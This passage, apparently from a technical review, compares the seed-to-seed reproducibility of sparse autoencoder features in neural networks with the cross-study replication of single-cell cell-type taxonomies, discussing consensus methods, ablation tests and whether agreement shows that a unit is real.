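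Comparing the final losses of many runs could help to separate the explanations. If SAEs with lower losses agree more, poor optimisation probably causes some of the disagreement. If SAEs with equally low losses disagree as much as the rest, a choice among near-equivalent dictionaries is more likely. The comparison would not be conclusive, because a loss function can have many local optima with almost the same value.

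Local optima may play a part even in the artificial data with 20 features in a plane. With a perfect encoder, the true dictionary would reconstruct every activation exactly using eight latents. A dictionary with other directions in the plane generally could not do this for activations that contain exactly one of the 20 features, because it would need two latents to replace that feature and would have to drop one of the other seven. If all features are equally likely, about a third of activations contain exactly one of the 20.

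Gerasimov and colleagues used similar cases to recover some of the missing features. They selected activations with exactly one active unstable latent, subtracted the contributions of the SAE's other latents, and grouped what was left with k-means. The centres of the groups were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own latents had been. The method requires knowing the number of true features in advance, and the corrected directions did not improve the SAE's reconstruction after the team retrained the encoder. Still, the data contained information about the individual features that the SAEs had not captured. With 20 directions in a plane, the nearest wrong direction is usually only a few degrees from the right one, so switching to the right one would reduce the training loss very little.

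## Consensus taxonomies and consensus dictionaries

People who use a taxonomy or a dictionary usually need a single list, even if repeated analyses give several. A consensus is a list meant to represent many runs or datasets. Researchers can build one by pooling all the data and analysing it once, by running the analysis many times and keeping the units that recur, or by constraining the method so that its runs give similar results.

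Any of these can raise agreement, but the causes may differ. If runs start far apart and end up close together, the data must have caused the convergence, at least given the method's assumptions. But runs that all begin from the same directions or use the same reference list might agree even on noise. A high agreement score is compatible with either case. A consensus may also leave out rare units, reconstruct the data less well, or hide where the runs disagreed.

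### Pooling the cells

Clustering raw counts from several laboratories together often groups cells by laboratory instead of by type. For example, *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex* reports that the RNA *Malat1* is more abundant in data from nuclei than in data from whole cells, because it stays in the nucleus. A nucleus and a whole cell therefore look different even when they are of the same type.

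Data integration removes such differences before joint clustering. Many methods find pairs of cells, one from each dataset, that are each other's nearest neighbours. They treat the two cells as the same type and the difference between them as technical, then subtract that difference from nearby cells. After integration, the motor cortex cells grouped mainly by type, although in some clusters the whole cells and nuclei still lay along a gradient.

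The main objection is that integration is designed to make datasets overlap, so the overlap is weak evidence that they share cell types. Suppose one laboratory has two equally common types with expression levels of 0 and 10. Another has types at 10 and 20, but its equipment adds 3 to every reading, so it records 13 and 23. A crude correction that gives both datasets the same average would subtract 13 from the second, moving its types to 0 and 10. Joint clustering would then find two clusters, each with cells from both laboratories. But the laboratories share only the type whose true level is 10, and its cells end up in different clusters.

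Matching nearest neighbours would solve this case by pairing 10 with 13 and subtracting 3. But if the second laboratory had only the type at 20, its nearest neighbour would be the type at 10, and the correction would merge two unrelated types.

MetaNeighbor avoids the problem by keeping the datasets separate, but it only links their lists of cell types and doesn't produce a single list that people can use. The motor cortex team therefore built its taxonomy by joint clustering and used MetaNeighbor as a separate check. The team also compared the taxonomy's 116 types with 102 that earlier work had defined in a neighbouring part of the motor cortex, and most matched one to one. This is better evidence than the overlap of the integrated datasets, because the older list existed before the taxonomy was built.

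Rare types fare fairly well under pooling, since several datasets together contain more of their cells. The main drawback is that pooling loses the record of disagreement between datasets, because every cell gets one joint label, whichever cluster its own laboratory would have put it in. In the joint taxonomy of the two whole-brain atlases, for example, few of the original clusters had a high-confidence match, but the labels alone don't show which clusters both datasets would have supported separately.

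A single SAE training run can pool activations from any number of texts. Pooling two sources removes the disagreement between dictionaries trained on each one separately, but it doesn't reduce the differences between dictionaries trained with different random seeds.

### Mapping new cells onto a reference

Once an atlas exists, a laboratory can skip clustering and assign its cells to the atlas's types. In the simplest form of reference mapping, software compares each new cell with the average expression profile of every reference cluster and gives it the label of the closest cluster. Other methods integrate the new cells with the reference cells, then label each new cell based on the labels of its nearest reference cells.

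Laboratories that map their cells to the same atlas will use the same names and boundaries, even along a gradient where separate clusterings would probably have placed the boundaries differently. This is useful, but the agreement comes from the shared atlas. Two laboratories that mapped their cells onto the same 5,000 clusters would share 5,000 names even if half the boundaries were arbitrary.

Mapping can also hide a cell type that the atlas lacks, because cells of that type receive the closest available label unless the software rejects poor fits. A laboratory can reduce this risk by reporting how well its cells fit. If many cells fall between two reference clusters, or none fall in a cluster that should be common, that is evidence against the reference.

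### Gene programs from many runs

Researchers can build another kind of consensus from repeated runs. For ordinary clustering, they can count how often each pair of cells lands in the same cluster and then cluster the cells by those counts. But the closest biological counterpart to the SAE problem is a method that doesn't put each cell in a single group.

*Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity* treats a cell's expression profile as a possible mixture of programs, which are sets of genes whose expression rises and falls together. Some programs reflect the cell's type, and others reflect what it is doing, such as dividing or responding to a lack of oxygen. The profile is then a sum of programs, much as an activation is a sum of features in a feature dictionary.

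Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for the programs by approximating the table of counts, X, as a product of two smaller tables:

X ≈ W H, with no negative entries in W or H

If X has a row for each gene and a column for each cell, each column of W is a program, and each column of H lists how much one cell uses each program. W corresponds to an SAE's decoder and H to its latents, although NMF usually has far fewer programs than genes and doesn't limit how many a cell can use. *Single-cell transcriptome landscape of circulating CD4+ T cell populations in autoimmune diseases* describes a case where NMF suited the data better than clustering. The T cells varied gradually, and the researchers suspected that clusters would divide them artificially, so they fitted 12 programs instead.

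NMF starts from random values and can stop at different solutions. Consensus NMF (cNMF) deals with this in several steps:

1. Run NMF many times with different seeds, using the same number of programs, K, each time.
2. Collect the programs from all the runs and discard outliers, whose nearest neighbours are far away.
3. Group the remaining programs into K clusters and take the median of each as a consensus program.
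4. Keep these programs fixed and recalculate how much each cell uses them.

*ORAI1 mutation with mixed loss- and gain-of-function properties causes immunodeficiency and HLH* applied cNMF to immune cells from a patient with an inherited immunodeficiency. The researchers ran it 200 times for each K from 5 to 30 and chose 17, the smallest K that gave a stable solution, so cNMF had to condense 3,400 programs (17 from each of 200 runs) into 17. They measured stability with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when the programs in a cluster are much nearer to each other than to those in any other cluster. Researchers generally choose K by weighing stability against reconstruction error, as in *Single-cell multiregion dissection of Alzheimer's disease*.

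Of the 17 programs, nine were reasonably active in at least one cell type, five were hardly used, and three were specific to particular samples. A program can therefore remain in a consensus over 200 seeds without recurring across people.

In simulations, cNMF accurately recovered both kinds of program and how much each cell used them. On real data it can miss rare programs, because a program that only a few seeds find looks like an outlier. Practical shortcuts can add to the loss. To save memory, the Alzheimer's researchers ran one of their analyses on 200 cells per major cell type. A program active in 1% of a type's cells would appear in about two of those 200. (They used 1,000 or 2,000 cells per subtype for a finer analysis of neurons and astrocytes.)

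Averaging can also produce a consensus that no run supports. In the earlier example of a plane, suppose half the runs learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and the other half learn 60, 180 and 300. Half the runs share each direction, so none is an outlier. Grouping the directions into three clusters pairs each with a neighbour and gives consensus directions at, for example, 30, 150 and 270 degrees, which no run learned. The silhouette score would be about 0.63, so an analyst who checked it would at least have a warning.

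### One dictionary from many seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues applied a similar idea to SAEs, but selected directions instead of averaging them. They went through the latents of several SAEs one by one and added each to a pool unless its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with one already there. They then estimated how often each pooled feature reappeared across the runs. They used the 16,384 features with the highest estimates as the decoder of a new SAE and tuned it on about 2 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the original training data.

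After this brief tuning, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least probable features did much worse, worse even than one trained from random weights for the same 2 million tokens. A language model could explain the most probable features slightly better (a mean score of 0.850 against 0.818), and single latents were slightly better at picking out a given concept. Scores on two tests of removing a concept by switching off latents fell a little, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

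Changing the type of SAE had made dictionaries more stable but reconstruction somewhat worse. The pooled dictionary avoided most of that loss, but Gerasimov and colleagues note that they showed this only for a dictionary assembled from several runs. Pooling also requires doing those training runs, although a modest number was enough to leave few unstable features.

The selection removes the latents that only one seed finds. These tend to matter little for reconstruction, but the selection could easily discard an interpretable one, such as Paulo and Belrose's latent for country names in Supreme Court citations. The full pool, with each feature's probability attached, would be more useful than the final dictionary to someone who wants an inventory of what the model represents. It would also preserve the record of where seeds disagree.

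Choosing features one at a time can also leave gaps, as the plane example shows. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.5, so all six enter the pool, each with a probability of about one half. If the new dictionary has room for three, it could get those at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, which can't represent a point at 240 degrees. Tuning would then have to turn one of them towards the gap. Something like this may have happened in GPT-2. In one example, every selected feature had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before tuning, and some fell below that afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less reproducible directions can be useful for reconstruction. Building two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of seeds and matching them would test the consensus more strictly.

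### Archetypes and a shared start

Constraining the training is cheaper than repeating it, if the constraint works. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed that every decoder vector should be a weighted average of real activations, so that training can't move it to a place where there are no data. With the decoder vectors as the rows of D, the rule is

D = W C

Here C is a fixed list of points that represent the data, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. There are too many real activations to list, so C held 32,000 k-means cluster centres. These centres don't reach the outer edge of the data, so a relaxed version adds a correction of limited length to each vector.

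On the vision model DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE had a mean matched cosine of 0.927 across four runs, compared with 0.542 for the TopK SAE. The relaxed version explained 89.3% of the variance, almost the same as TopK's 89.5%. Two variants of NMF were about as stable, at 0.925 and 0.933, but explained only 67% and 55% of the variance.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the stability to the starting point. All the runs used the same centres, and each decoder vector started out equal to the centre with the same number. The dictionaries were therefore identical before training, although the encoders and the order of the data differed. They distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, which is convergence from different starting points. Only stabilisation shows that the data constrain the result.

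To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the initialization, they also initialized an ordinary TopK SAE with the k-means centres. In the table, distance is 1 minus the mean matched cosine similarity, so lower values mean greater stability.

| | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained | Distance, Pythia 160M | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
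| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed better. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia with random weights W, so that their dictionaries began far apart. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a decoder vector to its nearest neighbour in the other run had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35. For TopK SAEs with random starts, it fell to 0.17. The archetypal constraint seems to have slowed convergence, even though the archetypal runs shared their cluster centres.

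Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the measurement. Activations often lie far from zero in a common direction, which makes any vectors near them look alike. The average cosine between the k-means centres for Pythia was 0.36, and it dropped to almost zero once they subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues report standardising their data, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung say the published code does not standardise it.

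These tests were small. The DINOv2 data came from pictures of rabbits and the Pythia data from one layer, and Brzozowski and Chung did not search for better settings. They acknowledge that longer training might change the order, and they have a rival method. Still, the comparison in the table shows, with few assumptions, that a shared start can produce stability without the constraint. Other groups have also had trouble with archetypal SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from them on text, and *Beyond SAEs* leaves them out of its comparison for lack of stable results.

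A shared starting point can still be useful, like a reference atlas. People who start from the published centres should get similar dictionaries, which makes it easier to refer to the same latent. But their agreement isn't evidence that someone who started elsewhere would find that latent.

### Constraining the weights

The rival method, *Aligned Training*, links each latent's encoder row w_i to its decoder vector d_i by requiring

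w_i · d_i = 1

To see why, suppose an activation is exactly c times d_i and latent i should rebuild it alone. Ignoring the offsets, the encoder has to output c, so w_i · (c d_i) = c and therefore w_i · d_i = 1. In ordinary SAEs, w_i · d_i is close to 1 for many latents but near zero for a second group, and the latents in this second group tend to be harder to interpret and less likely to have a counterpart in another SAE.

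Unlike a shared dictionary, this rule doesn't favour any particular directions, so two runs can still start far apart. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, it made the dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training and generally improved reconstruction. Part of the gain in similarity may come from having fewer dead latents, since dead latents lower the average over the whole dictionary. Dead latents made up about 20% of a small ReLU dictionary and nearly disappeared under this rule.

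*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests a simpler constraint, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. In TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 70M, the share of live features that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at the sparsest setting. The number of shared features therefore less than doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699).

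The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they have not yet made that comparison. Automatic explanation failed for 115 of 300 live latents sampled from the penalised SAE, and for none of the 300 from the one trained without the penalty. Among latents with explanations, adding the latent's vector to the model's activations changed the model's output in the expected way 13% of the time with the penalty and 6% without it.

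### Replacing the encoder

If an SAE's single-pass encoder picks the wrong latents, training adjusts the dictionary to fit them. Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which *Beyond SAEs* introduced in October 2026, removes the encoder and solves a small optimisation problem for each activation h:

minimise ½‖h − W_dec z − b_dec‖² + λ Σ z_i, with every z_i ≥ 0

The algorithm takes 30 steps towards the solution. ConSDL then keeps the chosen latents and refits their strengths without the penalty, because the penalty makes them too low. Next, it holds z fixed and updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, with an extra penalty when two latents that are active together have very similar directions. It then repeats the process with new activations.

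An experiment on artificial data supports the idea that encoders are a weak point. With a nearly correct dictionary of 3,072 features, a ReLU SAE's latents had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true values. Solving for the values directly, without changing the dictionary, raised this to 0.98.

ConSDL was compared with six types of SAE on two vision models and two language models, at three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order. ConSDL's mean matched cosine was 0.84, 17.6% above the average of the six SAE types. Its mean correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.78, 35.9% above their average.

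Those averages include some weak methods. Against the best alternative on each measure, ConSDL's gains were 1.9% in dictionary similarity and 13.3% in how consistently the latents fire, so its clearest advantage is in firing consistency. The closest alternative on dictionary similarity was MP-SAE, which is also iterative and chooses each latent to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. The choice of settings may have helped ConSDL a little. For ConSDL and the ReLU SAE, the researchers chose among settings of similar sparsity partly by how consistent the dictionaries were. They couldn't do this for TopK SAEs because the target sparsity fixes k. However, they found that several other ConSDL settings also beat the best alternatives.

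Duplicates can inflate this kind of score, since a dictionary with many copies of one direction is easy to match. Removing the penalty on similar latents raised the mean cosine on the vision model CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were duplicates, and merging them returned the score to 0.78. With the penalty there was only one duplicate, so the full method's score doesn't seem to be inflated in this way.

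ConSDL reconstructs about as well as the other methods, and its main drawback is the computation it requires. For the largest dictionaries, training took about 11 times as long per token as for a ReLU SAE, and applying the finished dictionary to Pythia took nearly 60 times as long. The experiments used only small models, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold for models with billions of parameters.

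ConSDL seems to achieve its agreement across seeds without losing rare or specific units. On CLIP, about 9,000 of its latents had a mean cosine above 0.7 with their matches in other seeds, compared with about 4,000 for the ReLU SAE, and many of the additional latents were finer-grained. For example, one ReLU latent responded broadly to beer bottles and related objects. Five ConSDL latents had cosines above 0.7 with it but only about 0.5 with one another, and they responded to more specific things such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass.

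ConSDL runs with different seeds therefore converge on a finer division of the same activations than ReLU SAE runs do. Because the runs started from different points, their agreement must come partly from the data, but the level of detail at which they agree also depends on the method.

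## Whether agreement shows that a unit is real

Recurrence alone cannot show that a unit is real if the method helps determine which units recur. Here, a cell cluster counts as real if its members share properties beyond the gene expression used to group them, such as shape, connections or developmental origin. A feature counts as real if the network's later layers depend on it, whether or not anyone has trained an SAE.

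Two arguments lead from replication to reality. One is about units that fail to recur:

1. If a unit is real, independent runs will find it.
2. Independent runs did not find this one again.
3. So it is not real.

The other is about units that do recur:

1. Independent runs found the same unit.
2. Neither chance nor a shared error explains the agreement.
3. So it is real.

In practice both are matters of degree, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

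odds after recurrence = odds before × P(recurs | real) / P(recurs | not real)

Suppose real units recur 90% of the time and spurious ones 10% of the time. Recurrence then multiplies the odds that a unit is real by 9, and failure to recur divides them by 9. But if the runs share an error that makes spurious units recur 80% of the time, recurrence multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. If real units instead recur only 20% of the time because they are hard to find, while spurious ones still recur 10% of the time, failure to recur lowers the odds by only 11%.

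### Real units that fail to recur

Small samples easily miss rare cell types. The SMART-Seq datasets in the motor cortex atlas had about 6,300 cells each. A type that makes up 0.01% of the tissue would average 0.63 cells in such a dataset, with a 53% chance (e^(−0.63)) of having none. Even one or two cells would not form a cluster. The smallest of the 11 subtypes that Crow and colleagues replicated had 25 cells across all three studies. A type ten times rarer would have had two or three, too few for anyone to name it.

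Paulo and Belrose found interpretable latents that appeared in only one run. These seem to be the same kind of case, but they are weaker evidence, because a good explanation of a latent does not show that the network uses the feature. Artificial data give stronger evidence, since the researcher knows which features are there. Gerasimov and colleagues built 20 features into their data, all crowded into one plane, so those features were real. Yet the latents in that plane seldom reappeared in other runs and often matched none of the 20.

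Agreement between seeds can also understate what SAEs have learned when they have more latents than the data has true features. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The latents that best matched the true features had a mean cosine of 0.95 with them, but the mean cosine between seeds was 0.77. The score between seeds covers all 160 latents, including the 80 spare ones. With spare capacity, several latents can match one true feature about equally well, and the seed determines which of them a run learns.

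The first argument holds when a run would very probably have found the unit if it existed. The mouse's lack of a good match for the primate Sncg interneurons is informative because researchers have sampled the mouse so thoroughly. Similarly, when at most four of 95 other seeds reproduce a latent, this shows that the activations and the training method do not determine that particular direction. Every run may still contain the information the latent carries, since unstable latents occupy much the same subspace each time.

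### Clusters that share an error

Clustering creates differences even where there are no groups. Suppose one gene's activity follows a bell curve in 200 cells of a single type, and an algorithm splits them into two groups at the mean. The group averages are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. A standard test, which assumes the groups were chosen without looking at the gene, puts that difference at about 19 standard errors.

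Song, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ClusterDE*, call it "double dipping" when an analyst uses the same data to define clusters and then to find their marker genes. They put artificial data containing only one cell type through the same clustering and testing, and compare the results with those from the real data. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* also warns that a test does not control the rate of false positives if it ignores that the clusters came from the same data.

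Pure noise should not replicate in a second dataset, so the bigger danger is variation that appears in every laboratory's data but is unrelated to cell type.

Dissociation could produce such variation. To sequence whole cells, experimenters first break up the tissue, usually with enzymes, and this can switch on stress genes. Strongly affected cells might then form their own cluster. *From Cluster to Claim* lists dissociation stress among the things that can shape a cluster, along with the cell cycle, metabolic state and ambient RNA (which leaks out of damaged cells). Laboratories with similar protocols could all find the same stressed cluster, and MetaNeighbor would count it as replicated. It isn't clear how often this happens, but the matching leftover groups in the pancreas data suggest that shared artefacts occur.

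Agreement is stronger evidence that a unit is real when the two runs are prone to different errors. Laboratories can extract nuclei from frozen tissue without first separating living cells from one another (dissociation). The Allen atlas was built mostly from whole cells and the Broad atlas from nuclei, so a cluster that appears in both is less likely to be a product of dissociation.

Adding more runs of the same kind does not have this benefit. Training 96 SAEs on the same activations gives a precise estimate of how often a latent recurs, but if the sparsity rule favours a spurious direction, it may do so in every run. The estimate is also less precise than the number of comparisons suggests. Nine runs give 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats the comparisons as dependent.

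### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can check for one kind of shared error in dictionaries by training SAEs on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any features the SAEs find must come from the text or the network's architecture.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, randomised their weights in several ways, and trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write explanations for 100 latents from each SAE. To test an explanation, they showed Llama passages with some tokens highlighted and asked whether those tokens activated the latent.

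In the largest model, the scores for the randomised networks overlapped with those for the trained one, though the trained network had a clearer advantage in the smaller models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare. A random network gives each word a distinctive vector, and an SAE can learn a latent for it. This fits the paper's finding that latents from randomised networks tended to fire on only one or a few distinct tokens, while latents from later layers of the trained network fired on a wider range. The random network's latents therefore track something in the text, not something the network learned in training.

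Agreement between seeds distinguishes a trained model from a randomly initialised one better than explanations do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of cosine thresholds, although many latents still had explanations that scored well. This suggests that the text and the architecture alone are not enough to make runs with different seeds agree.

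The random network may still have contained something to find, even though agreement collapsed. GPT-2 has about 50,000 distinct tokens, and a random network gives each an arbitrary direction. A dictionary of 16,384 latents cannot hold them all, so dictionaries trained from different seeds may have learned different tokens. The control also does not rule out other errors that seeds share. A sparsity rule that penalises separate latents for "blue" and "square" more than a single latent for "blue square" could make every seed learn the combination. This would happen only in a network that represents colours and shapes, so a random network would not reveal it.

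Good reconstruction is even weaker evidence that a unit is real. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the activations of a layer in SigLIP, a model that links images to text. These SAEs left 10.6% of the variance in the layer's activations unexplained, compared with 9.6% for SAEs trained on the activations themselves.

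### Tests with a known dictionary

With artificial data, researchers can check directly whether SAEs that agree more across seeds also match the true features better. Song and colleagues generated activations from 16 true features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs matched the true features with a mean cosine similarity of 0.97, and ReLU SAEs with 0.63. During training, agreement between seeds rose along with the match to the true features, and the two ended at similar values. In so few dimensions, two random sets of 16 directions would score roughly 0.6, so the ReLU SAEs had found little or nothing.

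Agreement and recovery also fell together when the dictionary was too small. With 80 latents for 800 true features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. Song and colleagues conclude that agreement is a practical lower bound on recovery.

*Beyond SAEs* extends the test to between 3,072 and 12,288 true features in 768 dimensions. About 60 features are active at a time, and the imbalance between common and rare features varies. Across seven methods and 16 settings, the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds correlated with their similarity to the true dictionary at r = 0.90. The correlation for the latents' activations was 0.99.

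In the same experiments, how well SAEs recovered the true dictionary depended strongly on the number of features and the type of SAE. With all features equally common, TopK SAEs had a mean cosine with the true dictionary of 0.98 when there were 3,072 features, but 0.23 when there were 9,216. ReLU SAEs reached 0.78 with 9,216 features and 0.37 with 12,288. Nobody knows which of these settings is most like a language model.

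A correlation of 0.90 across methods and settings shows that agreement is a good way to compare methods, but it does not give the probability that a particular recurring latent is real. The artificial data also contain little that could cause the same error in every seed, because the features occur independently. If two features always appeared together at the same relative strength, every run could learn their sum as one unit, and agreement would be perfect even though that unit is not in the true dictionary.

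The larger limitation is that the researchers built these activations as sums of fixed directions, and whether a trained network's activations have that form is disputed. ConSDL recovered the artificial dictionaries almost perfectly, but its mean agreement on real models was 0.84. Its developers suggest that real activations may contain more concepts, be more unbalanced, or not be sparse sums of directions.

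Theory doesn't close this gap. The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues use guarantees a single dictionary, given

k × C(m, k)²

suitably chosen activations, where m is the number of latents, k is the number active, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k from m. For m = 16 and k = 3 this is 940,800, about 19 times the number of activations in their experiment, so far fewer can evidently be enough. For their Pythia dictionaries, with 16,384 latents and 20 active, it exceeds 10^130.

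### Anatomy and electrical recordings

Evidence of a different kind is the best protection against a shared error. The six interneuron types from Paul's team provide such evidence because they did not come from clustering, and researchers had already recorded the cells' shape and electrical behaviour in detail. One of the six, the chandelier cell, which anatomists recognise by its distinctive axon, matched with a score of 0.99 a cluster that Tasic's team had found from gene expression and called "Pvalb Cpne5".

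The retina's bipolar cells are a more complete case. They carry signals from the light-sensitive cells to the retina's output neurons, and anatomists had already sorted them by shape and by the depth at which their axons end. Shekhar, Lapan and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Classification of Retinal Bipolar Neurons by Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, clustered about 25,000 mouse bipolar cells by gene expression and found 15 types. These included every type already known and two new ones, one with an unusual shape and position. The match with the known types is hard to attribute to an error in sequencing or clustering, since the older list depended on neither.

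In the cortex, the different kinds of evidence agree mainly on broad families of cells. In the Patch-seq data from Scala and colleagues, families such as the *Pvalb* and *Sst* interneurons differed in gene expression, shape and electrical behaviour, while most types within a family blended into one another. Within families, larger differences in gene expression still went with larger electrical differences, so the fine clusters carry information about how the cells behave, even if the boundaries between them are arbitrary.

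Failing to find differences in shape or electrical behaviour also does not settle whether two cell types are distinct, because they could look and fire alike but connect to different partners. Concluding that they are the same type repeats the first argument, with a second kind of measurement in place of a second run, and again assumes that the measurement would have detected the difference.

### Removing a feature, and removing its match

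Researchers can test a feature by intervening on it, since it has no shape or position to check. Ablation subtracts a latent's contribution, z_i d_i, from the activation and runs the later layers on what remains. Steering adds a multiple of d_i instead. If the feature's label is accurate, both interventions should change the model's behaviour predictably.

Ablation can show that a set of latents affects a model's behavior. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tests latents that seem to matter when a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. On one task, ablating nine of these latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of nine that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. The selected sets had a larger effect than the random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, though this doesn't show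 that every latent in a set contributes.

Steering results are less consistent. *ScopeSAE* (2026) selected latents associated with helpful or harmful responses. With the paper's own method, amplifying the helpful latents produced a response judged better than the original 62.5% of the time, and suppressing them did so 35.0% of the time. For the harmful latents, the figures were 35.7% for amplifying and 62.9% for suppressing. No other method in the comparison moved the results in the expected direction in all four tests.

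A failed intervention is hard to interpret. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that ablating one latent may have little effect because other latents carry the same information, or because the model can recover it from another token. Steering avoids this problem, but it pushes activations outside their normal range, so even a successful intervention may be weak evidence of what the model ordinarily does.

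A latent can also point in the right direction and still fail to detect its feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features had a matching latent with a cosine of at least 0.90, but two of these latents never fired when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a badly trained SAE. Some of the failures involved pairs of features that pointed in opposite directions. Bal's cosine ignores the sign, as the PW-MCC does, so a latent for one feature also counted as a match for its opposite. The latent never fired for that opposite feature, though steering with it in reverse still worked. In a published GPT-2 SAE, Bal tested 83 concepts and found good matches for seven, one of which was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real models.

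Li's experiment connects interventions to replication. He trained five ReLU SAEs in each of three settings on vision models, matched their latents one to one by decoder direction, and ablated each sampled latent and its match separately. If δ is the change in the model's output from ablating the first latent and δ′ is the change from ablating its match, then

error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first.

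Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when one SAE's decoder directions stayed random, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. A pair that passes is better evidence of a real unit than a pair of similar vectors, because the two latents have nearly the same effect on everything the model computes afterwards.

Li also measured the error at the layer where the SAE sits, which avoids running the rest of the model. It equals

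1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Whether this error was at most 0.25 predicted the outcome of the full test correctly for at least 98.7% of the pairs in every setting, on the first set of test images.

The formula implies that the usual standard for a shared feature, a decoder cosine of 0.7, is too loose for this purpose. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². An error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51, even if they fire on exactly the same tokens. Li's fitted rule for predicting a pass from directions alone required a decoder cosine of 0.96. Many pairs that count as the same feature at 0.7 are probably not interchangeable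 in use.

Passing the test shows that two latents do the same thing, but not that either one's label is accurate. Li wanted to check whether matched features kept their labels, but too few of them could be labeled from the image annotations.

Replicated features seem to matter more. In GPT-2, masking stable latents did far more damage than masking unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also found 4.5 times as many perfect explanation scores among the stable latents, and most latents with a match in the next layer were stable. But a latent can matter a great deal and still have a misleading label. None of these experiments tested this directly by steering with stable and unstable latents of similar frequency and comparing how often each has the predicted effect.

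### Three accounts of a list that partly recurs

One could argue that replicated units are discoveries and that the others are mostly failures of the method. The long-range "Sst Chodl" interneurons are a good example of a replicated unit, supported by data from three laboratories and by staining in tissue. Among features, about half the latents in the main GPT-2 experiment recurred in nearly every run. If these latents correspond to nothing in the network, it is hard to explain why dozens of runs from unrelated starting points reached the same directions, and why runs did not agree in this way when the network was random.

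This account does not easily explain why the stable share depends so much on the SAE. On the same GPT-2 activations, far more latents were stable in ReLU SAEs than in TopK SAEs. Either TopK runs miss some real features, or ReLU runs repeatedly find some that are not real, and the recurrence rates are not enough to determine which.

Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, regard a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activation space, rather than as the list of features that the model truly uses. Researchers can then divide its categories further. Low overlap is only part of the case for this view. If there were a single correct list, larger dictionaries ought to converge on it, but in their experiments the overlap fell as dictionaries grew. Two dictionaries can also score equally well on every term of the training loss, as in the plane example, and meta-SAEs can break many latents down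 further. Taxonomists similarly choose whether to work with 34 classes of brain cell or 5,322 clusters.

Song and colleagues reply that a useful decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable, and that researchers cannot easily check an account of how a model works if the features in it change from run to run. Both points are true, but Paulo and Belrose could accept them, since a shared convention would also provide stability. The uneven results are a bigger problem for their position. If no decomposition were privileged in any way, one would not expect half the latents to recur almost every time and another tenth almost never.

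The remaining possibility is that the real units are coarser than the listed ones. They would be broad types in cells, such as the families that Patch-seq separates, and subspaces in networks, where the directions found within each subspace vary with the seed. This would explain why fine units fail to match while the regions that contain them recur, and it fits the motor cortex team's conclusion that much of the finest structure is continuous variation.

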